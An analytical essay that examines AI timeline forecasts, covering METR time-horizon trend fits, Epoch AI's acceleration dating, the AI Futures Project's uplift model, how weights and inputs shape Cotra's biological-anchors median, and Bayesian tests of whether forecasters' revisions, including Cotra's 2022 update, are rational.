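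Extending METR's long-run trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes gives a time horizon of roughly 6.4 hours in early July 2026. If progress follows a sigmoid that has just passed its inflection, there is room for about one more doubling, so the curve would level off near 13 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, was at least 16 hours, and the November figure for Astra was about a working week. Both figures count against a plateau near 13 hours, although METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set used in May.

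The sigmoid had fitted its own data well, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. But that comparison favours the sigmoid, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise errors in minutes and then compared the curves on the same measure, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, a 10% miss on a horizon of 173 minutes adds about 300 to the squared error, while a tenfold miss on GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds adds almost nothing.

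Second, an exponential is a special case of a sigmoid, because the early part of a sigmoid with a high enough ceiling and a late enough inflection is practically exponential. The best-fitting sigmoid can therefore never do worse than the best exponential on the data used to fit both, if both use the same measure of error. The sigmoid's extra parameter would lower the error even if growth were exponential and the data were just noisy.

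Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison unfair and say they aimed to show that a plateau was plausible. A good fit to past data can show that, but it can't show that a plateau is more likely than continued growth, because the two curves differ mainly in the future. METR argues against fitting a sigmoid at all for a related reason: when the data cover only the early part of the curve, small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

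That argument also limits what the failed ceiling proves. Anyone could refit the sigmoid to include Opus 4.6 and get a later inflection and a higher ceiling. Each new fit would count as evidence only if it predicted the performance of models released after it.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that nobody can settle whether AI is improving exponentially without a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists. This is a strong objection to claims about capability in general, but a weaker one to a forecast of when the horizon will reach 167 hours, because relabelling the scale changes the shape of the curve without changing the date it crosses that level.

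### Dating the acceleration

A forecaster can also fit two straight lines with a break between them. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reported that the best score on its index had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. That implies a rate of about 8 points a year before the break.

April 2024 appears to be the date at which two lines fit the scores best. It doesn't match an obvious event, since the first reasoning models didn't come out until that September. If the date was chosen for its fit, the difference in slopes has to pass Andrews's stricter test for an unknown break date. A difference of 7 points a year would then need a standard error below 2.4 points rather than 3.6.

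The data may not be that precise. The interval that Ho and colleagues gave for their trend implies a standard error of about 10%, or 1.5 points a year on the current scale. If the slope since April 2024 is that precise, the earlier slope must have a standard error below 1.9 points, and the index has few leading models from those years. A test that treated April 2024 as fixed in advance would accept a standard error of 3.3 points. Searching for the best break also tends to exaggerate the size of the change. There was probably some acceleration, since METR's horizons also grew faster after 2024, but the 90% figure and the April 2024 date are both less certain than they look. METR's horizons aren't fully independent evidence, because Epoch AI uses them in its index.

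A later claim dates the acceleration differently. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR study of Anthropic's internal data. The study found that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's comparison period began in March 2024, so its slow period covers most of the months that Epoch AI's claim treats as fast. Both claims can be true, since one concerns a single company and the other the best models from any company. But METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger.

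The result also depends on which models are included. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change in the speed of progress. He thinks adding unreleased models makes that explanation hard to sustain, and doing so raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models to the company catching up with its rivals.

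A one-time jump and a lasting speed-up have very different effects on a forecast. Seven doublings at four months each take 28 months. A jump worth one doubling shortens the time to 24 months, while a lasting 1.9-fold speed-up shortens it to less than 15.

Smaller disagreements about the window still matter. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the two rates give doubling times of 111 and 130 days, so seven doublings would take about four and a half months longer at the slower rate.

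### What counts as arrival

The threshold is harder to check than the window because no later measurement can show that a forecaster picked the right one. The meaning of an hour on METR's scale also matters, because METR's tasks are self-contained and automatically scored, and its human times are for people new to the problem. Naam compared estimates on that scale with figures from inside AI companies, where models complete 80% of real tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He puts the estimates for METR's kind of task at 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

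A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so a forecaster who required a one-month horizon on real company work would add 1.2 years to the date at METR's fastest doubling time and 2.7 years at its slowest. Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would add more. But OpenAI's figures aren't a fixed benchmark. The Russian report notes OpenAI's warning that its staff may give agents different tasks as the models improve. If those tasks are harder, the figures will understate progress.

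The AI Futures Model needs a threshold of this kind to forecast the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon this requires from three years to one. That removed log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months per doubling. So roughly a third of his median's move from late 2029 to mid-2028 came from lowering the threshold.

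That share assumes a constant doubling time. If the first doubling from a 12-hour horizon took four months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the final 1.6 doublings would take just under three months. The cut would then account for about a sixth of the move.

In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project explained why this threshold is hard to set. It is unclear which finite time horizon, if any, would correspond to an Automated Coder, and people disagree strongly about how much the horizon trend will speed up as effective compute grows. These are good reasons to revise the threshold, but they support a wide range of thresholds better than one year in particular.

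The group's most heavily weighted forecast uses programmer speedup, or coding uplift, instead. A simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, where an uplift of 2 means that engineers work twice as fast:

months to arrival = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Changing one of them at a time, using other values mentioned in the update, gives:

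| Estimates | Months to arrival |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | 15 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 |

Switching from time horizon to uplift made the date much less sensitive to the uncertain threshold but much more sensitive to the present level of uplift, which is also uncertain. The figure of 4 is an average from a survey of Anthropic's employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. The figure of 1.04 is the bottom of the range in a METR study, and METR thought that range was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The group itself says that time horizon is easier to measure than uplift.

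The group's forecasts from uplift, revenue and time horizon all gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. He stresses that he guessed the inputs without working out in his head what dates they would give.

This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate teams would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and many of those inputs were judgements. For example, Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they expected a slowdown and used a median of five- to sevenfold. At that rate, each tenfold increase takes 14 to 17 months instead of 12. They acknowledge in the update that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Eli Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift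 estimates.

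## How much do the weights matter in the biological-anchors forecast?

The AI Futures Project's forecasters could compare their guesses with measured horizons, revenue and surveys. Cotra had almost no such evidence when she divided probability among her biological anchors, so all her weights are free weights. Some large changes to the weights barely move the median date, even though the anchors span thirteen orders of magnitude, while other changes that Cotra thought defensible move it by about twenty years.

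### Six anchors and a remainder

The third part of *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) gives the weights. The table lists them with each anchor's median training requirement.

| Anchor | What training would take | Median, in operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain does from birth to adulthood | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
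| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than all of these | Unknown | None | 10% |

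The three "horizon" anchors share one formula:

training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs while processing one second's worth of human experience. Cotra centred it on 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, which she took to be about F/30. K and α describe how the amount of training data grows with P, with α around 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, while feedback on running a company might take years. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty, and these three anchors differ only in H.

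Epoch AI's summary of the report swaps two of the weights, giving 15% to the short horizon and 20% to the long one. It also puts their medians at 10³² and 10³⁷. Each range of horizons spans a factor of 1,000, so each median should be about 1,000 times the one before it, which would put the outer two near 3 × 10³¹ and 3 × 10³⁷. Both sets of medians are probably rounded from these values.

Cotra first put 90% on the evolution anchor's amount of compute, or less, being enough, and 80% on the long-horizon anchor's amount or less. She then gave 5%, 20%, 10% and 30% to the four anchors below the long horizon, which left 15% for the long-horizon anchor and 10% for the evolution anchor. She described this division as "dependent on intuitive priors that may differ from person to person". She thought someone could defend lowering the 90% to about 75%, or the 80% to about a third.

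### From a requirement to 2050

The medium-horizon anchor shows how a requirement becomes a date. Cotra estimated that training AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ operations and cost about $1 million, so a dollar bought roughly 10¹⁷ operations. If the price halves every two and a half years, a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025. She assumed that the largest training run that year would cost $1 billion, which pays for 4 × 10²⁶ operations. The anchor's median is about 75 million times higher. By 2045, under her assumptions:

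- the price of computation has halved eight times, a 256-fold gain;
- spending has grown nearly 400-fold, after reaching its ceiling of 1% of American GDP in the early 2040s;
- algorithms have become 1,000 times more efficient, the most she allowed for this anchor.

Together these multiply what a developer can do by about 100 million, so the budget covers the median requirement in about 2045.

The full forecast repeats this for every value of every anchor and adds the results using the weights above. Epoch AI reports the output as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The 10% weight on "more than all of these" counts as no arrival this century.

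### Changing only the weights

A simplified version of the model, small enough to work out by hand, makes it possible to change the weights and nothing else. It treats each anchor as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on its median with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, and keeps Cotra's assumptions about prices, spending and algorithms. It gives a probability of 8% by 2030, 51% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2049. These results closely match Cotra's published figures, partly because the standard deviation was chosen to fit them.

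| Weights | Median date |
|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2049 |
| Equal weights of 15% on each anchor, 10% on "more than all of these" | 2049 |
| Medium horizon only | 2045 |
| Medium horizon only, with 10% on "more than all of these" | 2047 |
| Short horizon only | 2037 |
| Long horizon only | 2063 |
| "More than all of these" raised from 10% to 25% | 2057 |
| Long horizon or cheaper lowered from 80% to a third, with the difference going to evolution | about 2070 |

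Weighting the anchors equally gives the same median date as Cotra's weights. Her judgments about the anchors' relative plausibility therefore barely changed the headline date, although they did affect the chances of very early and very late arrival.

Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the model's estimates. He is roughly right about the median. The anchors below the medium horizon have 35% of the weight, and everything above it, including the remainder, has another 35%, so if the anchors didn't overlap, the 50% mark would fall exactly in the middle of the medium-horizon anchor. The full mixture's median is two to four years later than that of the medium-horizon anchor alone, because the anchors do overlap and the remainder never adds any probability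 of arrival.

This cancelling depends on the balance of the weights. The swap in Epoch AI's summary would upset it slightly and make the median about two years later. Lowering the 80% to a third, which Cotra could imagine somebody doing, would eliminate it and make the median two decades later.

Alexander's claim also fails for the early and late ends of the forecast. If the forecast uses only the medium-horizon anchor, the chance of arrival by 2030 falls from 8% to about 3%, and the chance by 2100 rises from 78% to about 93%. The 2030 probability matters to someone deciding whether to prepare for AI within ten years, and most of the 8% comes from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which together have only a quarter of the weight.

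The median is least sensitive to the evolution anchor. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, estimated evolution's computation from the energy that the earth receives from the sun. They got upper bounds of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰, a little below Cotra's 10⁴¹. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that a true upper bound would have to simulate evolution down to its molecules, and puts the computation required at about 10⁷⁰. Replacing Cotra's figure with any of these in the simplified model changes the median by less than a year, because the evolution anchor contributes less than one percentage point to the chance of arrival by 2050. Using 10⁷⁰ would lower the chance of arrival by 2100 by about five percentage points, though.

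### Hobbhahn's versions

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, produced the best-known reworking of the model. Astral Codex Ten singles him out among the later critics, partly because he expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had. His three versions are a best guess, an aggressive one, and an "independent impression", which also reflects considerations outside the model.

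| | Cotra | Independent impression | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 30% | 24% | 40% |
| Genome | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 31% | 35% | 20% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 13% | 17% | 10% |
| Evolution | 10% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Algorithms double in efficiency every | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 1–1.3 years |
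| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 3 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Model's processing rate (brain = 1) | 10 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Median date | 2052 | 2041 | 2036 | 2032 |

The date in the last row is up to twenty years earlier than those in the first six, but Hobbhahn changed the weights and the other inputs together, so the difference can't be attributed to the weights alone.

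A quick way to separate them is to take a weighted average of the exponents of the six medians. Cotra's weights give about 34.6 and Hobbhahn's aggressive ones about 32.4, so his reweighting lowers the typical requirement by a factor of roughly 150. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the rate Alexander says Cotra expected, the lower requirement is met about four years earlier. Her assumptions for the years after 2025 imply slower growth, about tenfold every two and a half years, which makes the difference five or six years.

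This arithmetic is limited because it uses an average exponent, while the forecast is a median, and the two can behave quite differently. Putting the evolution anchor at 10⁷⁰, for example, would raise the average by more than three orders of magnitude but hardly change the median date. Growth in compute also slows once spending reaches its ceiling, so a given factor of compute corresponds to more years in the 2040s than in the 2030s.

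The simplified model avoids both problems. With all of Hobbhahn's aggressive inputs, its median is 2031, close to his 2032, so it seems to capture the main effects. Those inputs move the median 18 years earlier, from 2049. The weights account for eight or nine of those years if they are changed first, but only about four if they are changed last, after the other inputs have already made every anchor cheaper and quicker to reach. Neither order is more correct, but in both, the other inputs account for more of the change than the weights do.

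His three versions also show this without any model. The weights in the independent impression imply slightly less training compute than those in the best guess, with an average exponent of 33.5 against 33.7. But the independent impression has a median five years later because its other inputs are less optimistic.

Of those inputs, model size has the largest effect. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times the brain's processing rate, and Hobbhahn's aggressive version assumes a tenth. In her formula, that hundredfold reduction in F also reduces P a hundredfold, and so P^0.8 about fortyfold. The requirement of each horizon anchor therefore falls by a factor of about 4,000. In the simplified model, this change alone moves the median from 2049 to 2038, a larger shift than the whole set of aggressive weights produces. Model size isn't normally called a weight, but Cotra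 set it by judgement, as she did the weights.

In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute kept Cotra's training requirements and weights but replaced her assumptions about prices, spending and algorithms. The new inputs came from a 2022 tournament in which 31 or 32 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, answered each relevant question. The median moved from 2050 to about 2090, with a range from about 2065 to after 2100. Spending made the most difference. The superforecasters' answers implied that the cost of the largest training run would double every 8.4 years, compared with every 2.5 years in Cotra's figures. Changing these inputs while keeping the weights fixed moved the median by about forty years, twice as far as Hobbhahn's aggressive version did and in the other direction.

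Hadshar also warns that these inputs matter much less if training turns out to be cheap. A developer who can already nearly afford the required training won't have to wait long, even if prices and budgets change slowly. The weights and the growth rates can't really be judged separately, which is another reason the order of Hobbhahn's changes affects how much each appears to matter.

### Why this is not ordinary overfitting

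Free weights usually lead to overfitting because the forecaster fits them to past outcomes. Cotra had no past outcomes to fit the weights to, so adding anchors could not inflate R-squared.

The multiple-testing corrections can't be applied to the weights either, because a weight of 20% on the short horizon has neither a p-value nor a record of past errors. Dividing a 5% significance threshold by the number of weightings Cotra tried would be meaningless even if she had kept a perfect count.

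Cotra did use one piece of evidence about outcomes, that transformative AI hadn't yet arrived. She gave no probability to requirements below AlphaStar's 10²³ operations, and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷, with smaller reductions towards the top of that range. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. By Bayes' rule, each anchor's weight should then shrink in proportion to the probability it lost, but Cotra adjusted the weights by judgement. She described the evidence as almost a twofold update against the lifetime anchor, although losing 30% is only about a 1.4-fold update. The difference hardly affects the forecast, because the lifetime anchor's final weight is 5%.

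The weights are a prior, a belief held before the decisive evidence comes in. Using a prior is legitimate, and a forecaster with no outcomes can't avoid it. It is still useful to publish the dates that other defensible weights give. Cotra made this easy by releasing conservative and aggressive forecasts alongside her best guess, and a spreadsheet in which readers could enter their own numbers.

### Tuning to a date that seems reasonable

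A forecaster without outcome data can still fit the weights to a belief about what the answer should be. Suppose their first set of weights gives a date of 2110. That seems absurdly late to them, so they re-examine the evolution anchor, find a good reason to doubt it, and lower its weight. They would not have re-examined it if the date had been 2050. Each adjustment may be honest and even correct, but the final date then mostly reflects what the forecaster believed at the start. This is the problem of forking paths, with intuition guiding the choices instead of data.

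Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, made this accusation in an essay written as an invented dialogue. He cited "Platt's law", named after Charles Platt, which says that any forecast of strong AI puts it thirty years after the forecast is made. Vernor Vinge had predicted superhuman intelligence "within thirty years" in 1993, and Cotra's 2020 report had a median of 2050. Yudkowsky's character says he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" had made the model's result match so exactly a figure that psychology had already determined.

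A commenter on the essay interpreted this more kindly, suggesting that mixture weights tuned to give a median that matches Platt's law make the report acceptable to people who would dismiss an earlier date. Once those people take the report seriously, they can lower the weights of the larger anchors themselves and get an earlier forecast. The commenter gave no evidence that Cotra had tuned the weights, and thought the report was useful mainly for people who expected AI only after 2100.

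Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy at the time, answered Yudkowsky in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He thought Yudkowsky had exaggerated both the law and how closely the biological-anchors forecast matched it. He expected that a trend line through past forecasts would predict a wait of more than thirty years for a forecast made in 2020. He also saw nothing wrong with resembling earlier forecasts. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI between 2010 and 2020. Karnofsky's own median was about 2060, and by that standard he found Moravec's prediction impressive for its time. If human-level AI arrives around the middle of this century, "a few decades" was a good forecast for most of the past few decades.

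A commenter then fitted the trend line. With every past forecast included, the wait was longer than thirty years, as Karnofsky had said it should be. When the commenter excluded predictions later than 2100, a cutoff they admitted was arbitrary, the median wait was 25 years and the law looked passable. So even the test of Platt's law depends on a choice made after seeing the data.

Karnofsky's other argument is less helpful to his side. His own median was forty years away, and several people he knew got fifteen years or less from the same report, so he concluded that the method doesn't automatically lead to one date. That is true, but it is also what Yudkowsky meant by "underdetermined". If reasonable people can get anything from fifteen to forty years out of a model, then the date each person gets depends a good deal on that person. In a later forum exchange, a forecaster recalled adjusting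 the inputs to Cotra's spreadsheet one at a time until it reflected his own views, and getting a median of about 2030. Another participant asked why he didn't admit that the intuition came first. He replied that, as far as he could tell, playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

Cotra probably didn't use the weights to reach a preferred date, since equal weights would have given her the same one. If she did steer towards 2050, even without noticing, she had more room to do so through the choice of anchors, the tenfold allowance for model size and the growth rates. She reports some of her steering openly. She declined to lower the evolution anchor partly because that would have put it below the long-horizon anchor, which felt "somewhat strange" to her, and she called leaving it alone "an easy fudge" to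 make up for other omissions. Karnofsky says that both he and Cotra tended to push their dates later than the report alone would suggest, because they felt that a claim this dramatic carried a burden of proof. Those adjustments are reasonable, but they mean that the published median partly reflected a decision about how cautious to be. The same may be true of Cotra's later move to 2040.

Hobbhahn tried to guard against tuning. He says he collected his disagreements with the report before changing the model, and would have argued for a later date if they had supported one. For his independent impression, however, he openly chose weights that produced a date he already thought right. He adjusted them to account for wars, pandemics and other things the model leaves out, and advises readers to ignore the weights and look only at the resulting distribution.

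The superforecasters' answers show what can happen when nobody tunes a model's inputs to fit an expected date. The superforecasters answered separate questions about chip prices, training costs and image-recognition efficiency, without considering what date their answers would together imply. Hadshar put those answers into Cotra's model, which gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the median superforecaster put the chance at 3.75%. Anyone tuning the inputs to match their own beliefs would have noticed this ninefold gap and closed it. But the lack of tuning isn't the only reason for the gap, because the superforecasters probably didn't accept Cotra's model or her training requirements.

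## When does revising the estimates afterwards weaken a forecast?

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She may have learned something new, found a mistake, or thought harder about what she already knew. She may also have drifted towards a date that had come to feel right. Readers can't tell which from the new date alone, so they have to examine the reasons for the change before deciding how much to trust it.

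### Four reasons to revise

A forecast is useful as evidence if people can learn more from it than what the forecaster believed before doing the work. How a revision affects this depends on the reason for it.

The simplest reason to revise a forecast is new evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive by 2035. A new model then does something that the forecaster considers three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2035 as in one where it doesn't. The odds go from 1:4 to 3:4, so the probability should rise to 43%. The revised forecast is better, but the forecaster's track record still has to include the original 20%.

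Correcting an error also improves a forecast. In July 2025, for example, Lifland moved his median for artificial general intelligence from 2031 to 2033 after corrections to his timelines model. But a forecaster who looks for errors only when the date seems wrong can end up with the wrong date even if every correction is right. Suppose a model contains ten mistakes that each shift the date by two years, and five make it too early while five make it too late, so they cancel out. A forecaster who thinks the date is too late and fixes only the five mistakes that delayed it will end up with a date ten years too early.

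Further reflection on old evidence is harder to judge. Bayes' rule doesn't allow for it, because the rule describes a reasoner who has already worked out everything the evidence implies. Real forecasters haven't, so thinking for longer can help them, but they have no new data and may count the same fact twice. Someone who shortened their timeline when GPT-3 came out in 2020, and shortened it again two years later after thinking about GPT-3, should be able to say what they missed the first time.

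Revising the inputs after seeing the model's output weakens a forecast most, because if the model is tuned to give an expected date, its output only reflects the forecaster's opinion. It is still fair to look for a mistake when the date seems odd, as long as the forecaster would have made the same correction if the date had looked right.

Adjusting inputs in this way can be rational. Someone who believes that AI is close, but also believes inputs that put it a century away, has to give up one belief or the other. The adjusted model may then summarize their views well, but its date isn't separate evidence for their opinion.

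### What a forecaster can foresee

Bayesian reasoning sets a standard for revisions:

probability today = expected value of the probability tomorrow

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an event at 30% but thinks next year's tests are equally likely to move that estimate to 40% or 60%. Their estimate today should already be 50%, the average of the two, because a forecast should include any revision the forecaster can foresee.

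This standard applies to the average revision, so the direction of the next one can still be predictable. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the opposite belief a common misconception. Someone who gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within five years should be 90% confident that this probability will fall to zero by the end of that period. The average revision is still zero because the unlikely rise, from 10% to 100%, is nine times as large as the likely fall.

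The standard also limits the size of predictable revisions. A forecaster whose estimate is 15% can't also think it will probably be above 30% next year, because the average of their possible future estimates would then be above 15% even if all the others were zero.

People sometimes tell a forecaster who keeps making small revisions in one direction to notice the trend and make the whole revision at once. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* suggests that this advice comes from the same principle, but argues against the advice. A steady drift can be rational when the evidence against a claim would come as a rare shock. For example, a homeowner grows a little more confident in a second-hand boiler each week it works, but shouldn't become certain in the first week. The advice is more reasonable when a forecaster gives much the same reason for every revision.

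### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the Bayesian standard into a test. For an event with probability p, they measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0 or 100%. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a Bayesian,

expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty

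Suppose p becomes q after one revision. Movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The forecaster already knows 2p − 1, and p − q averages zero by the Bayesian standard, so the whole expression averages zero.

In their example, a person watches two coin tosses and starts with a 25% belief that both will be heads. If the first toss is tails, the belief drops to zero, a movement of 1/16 when measured as the squared change. If it is heads, the belief rises to 50% and then goes to either 0 or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

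A person's beliefs move too much if they keep changing without becoming more certain, and too little if they become certain with hardly any change. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to over three thousand forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than they should have. In prices on a large sports-betting market, movement was close to equal to the reduction in uncertainty once the researchers removed very rapid changes.

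A single revision almost never provides enough evidence to reject a forecaster's rationality, because a Bayesian's movement equals the fall in uncertainty only on average. Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2036 went from 15% to 35%. Her movement was 0.2², or 0.04, while her uncertainty rose from about 0.13 to 0.23 (a fall of −0.10), so movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 0.14. A perfect Bayesian at 15% could have had a 3/7 chance of going to 35% and a 4/7 chance of going to zero. Going to zero would have given a difference of −0.105, which exactly balances the 0.14 once each is weighted by its probability.

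A Bayesian's estimate can have up to a p/q chance of rising from p to q. Since q is at most 1, this limit is above 5% for any rise that starts above 5%, so no test at the usual 5% level can reject such a rise as inconsistent with Bayesian updating. The test can reject only rises of more than twentyfold, which have to start below 5%. A jump from 1% to 30%, for example, has at most a 3.3% chance.

A series of revisions can fail the test. Starting from 15%, expected movement can't exceed 0.1275, so there is at most a 5% chance that total movement exceeds 2.55. Exceeding it would take 64 revisions as large as Cotra's. Pooling many sets of beliefs gives Augenblick and Rabin's test more power, but their rule of thumb requires a total movement of at least 3. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project commits to regular revisions, which will build up a record. But if a probability changes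 by 10 points every quarter, each change adds only 0.01, and total movement would take 75 years to reach 3. Pooling several groups' forecasts would be quicker, though the groups react to much of the same news.

Random noise also looks like excess movement. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to AI systems, explains that noise with variance σ² in each reported belief adds 2σ² to the expected movement at every step. If a forecaster's answers vary by about 5 points from day to day, 20 quarterly reports after the initial one add 0.1 of spurious movement. That is nearly as much as a forecaster starting at 15% should show over the life of the forecast. Cotra said that her 2020 numbers would have been meaningfully different on different days or under different framings.

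The test also needs probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin show that a sequence of expected values can't fail the test unless we know how uncertain the forecaster was about the quantity, because the size of a revision can only be judged relative to that uncertainty. The same problem affects median dates, so Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040 can't be tested without the probabilities behind it.

### Cotra's 2022 update

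Cotra's new forecast gave 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050. In 2020 she had given 15% by 2036 and 50% by 2050. She converted the change for 2036 into a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable her observations would have to be if AI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't:

(0.35/0.65) / (0.15/0.85) ≈ 3

For 2050 the odds ratio was only 1.5. Neither this ratio nor the one for 2036 is precise. If the true change for 2036 was from 20% to 30%, the ratio is 1.7, and if it was from 10% to 40%, it is 6. Some readers also thought the new forecast had an odd shape, because it gave about 10% by 2026, only 5 more points over the next four years, and then 20 more over the six years after that.

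Cotra gave seven reasons for an earlier date, roughly in order of importance, and some for a later one. They fall into three of the four cases:

| Reason | Effect on the date | Case |
|---|---|---|
| AI that automates most AI research would be enough; it needn't do nearly every remote job | Earlier | Reflection |
| Such an AI might not need to learn new skills efficiently, so cheaper training could work | Earlier | Reflection |
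| Simply scaling up language models deserves a separate anchor | Earlier | Reflection |
| Profitable AI would attract research money, and AI would speed up the research | Earlier | Reflection |
| Larger models kept improving without hitting a wall | Earlier | New evidence |
| Some benchmark scores rose faster than forecasters had predicted | Earlier | New evidence |
| A dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed | Earlier | Mostly a corrected error |
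| For a given model size, efficient training needs more data than she had thought | Later | New evidence |
| A $1 billion training run by 2025 looked less likely | Later | New evidence |

The first four reasons on Cotra's list all come from reflection. Most importantly, she had pictured AI that could automate science in general, leading to an explosion of technology, but she came to think that AI that automated only its own development would lead there almost as fast. If people would need ten years to build a scientist AI, and AI made the development work ten times faster, it would take one year. She could have made that argument in 2020, so her likelihood ratio of 3 doesn't measure only new evidence. Her explanation of the ratio includes "logical updates from thinking more".

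The reflection also changed inputs to the model. The short-horizon anchor was originally based on feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds of experience, with a geometric mean of about 32 seconds. A pure language model gets feedback after about one second. In her formula, training computation is proportional to the time before feedback, so the new anchor needed about a thirtieth as much computation.

New evidence contributed less. In 2020 she already gave an 80% chance that existing methods would work if scaled up far enough. Suppose that methods that weren't going to work had a 50% chance of visibly failing within two years. Two years without a failure would then raise her estimate from 80% to only 89%. She described this update as modest, which is consistent with the calculation.

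The price correction is the easiest reason to check. As Hadshar summarises it, Cotra had based her estimate on an older chip when a newer one was two to three times as powerful. She had also used rental prices, although large companies pay a third to a half as much, and had assumed that developers use a third of a chip's capacity, which later rose to about half. Together, these corrections lower the price of computation by a factor of about 9.4 (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5). The rise in utilisation was partly new evidence, but the other two corrections fixed mistakes. Cotra had assumed that effective compute grows tenfold every two and a half years until budgets reach their ceiling, so the whole correction brings the date forward by about two and a half years, roughly a quarter of her ten-year revision.

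The finding about training data shows that whether new evidence makes a forecast earlier or later can depend on the forecasting model. In 2022, researchers found that efficient training requires data to grow in proportion to model size, whereas Cotra had assumed that data grows as model size to the power of about 0.8. She had based the model's size on the brain, so more data meant more computation and a later date. One reader objected that a more efficient training method can't make AI more expensive, since developers could still use the old one. The objection is right for any fixed level of performance. Cotra's reasoning works only if one believes that the brain is a guide to the model's size and that a model of that size needs efficient training.

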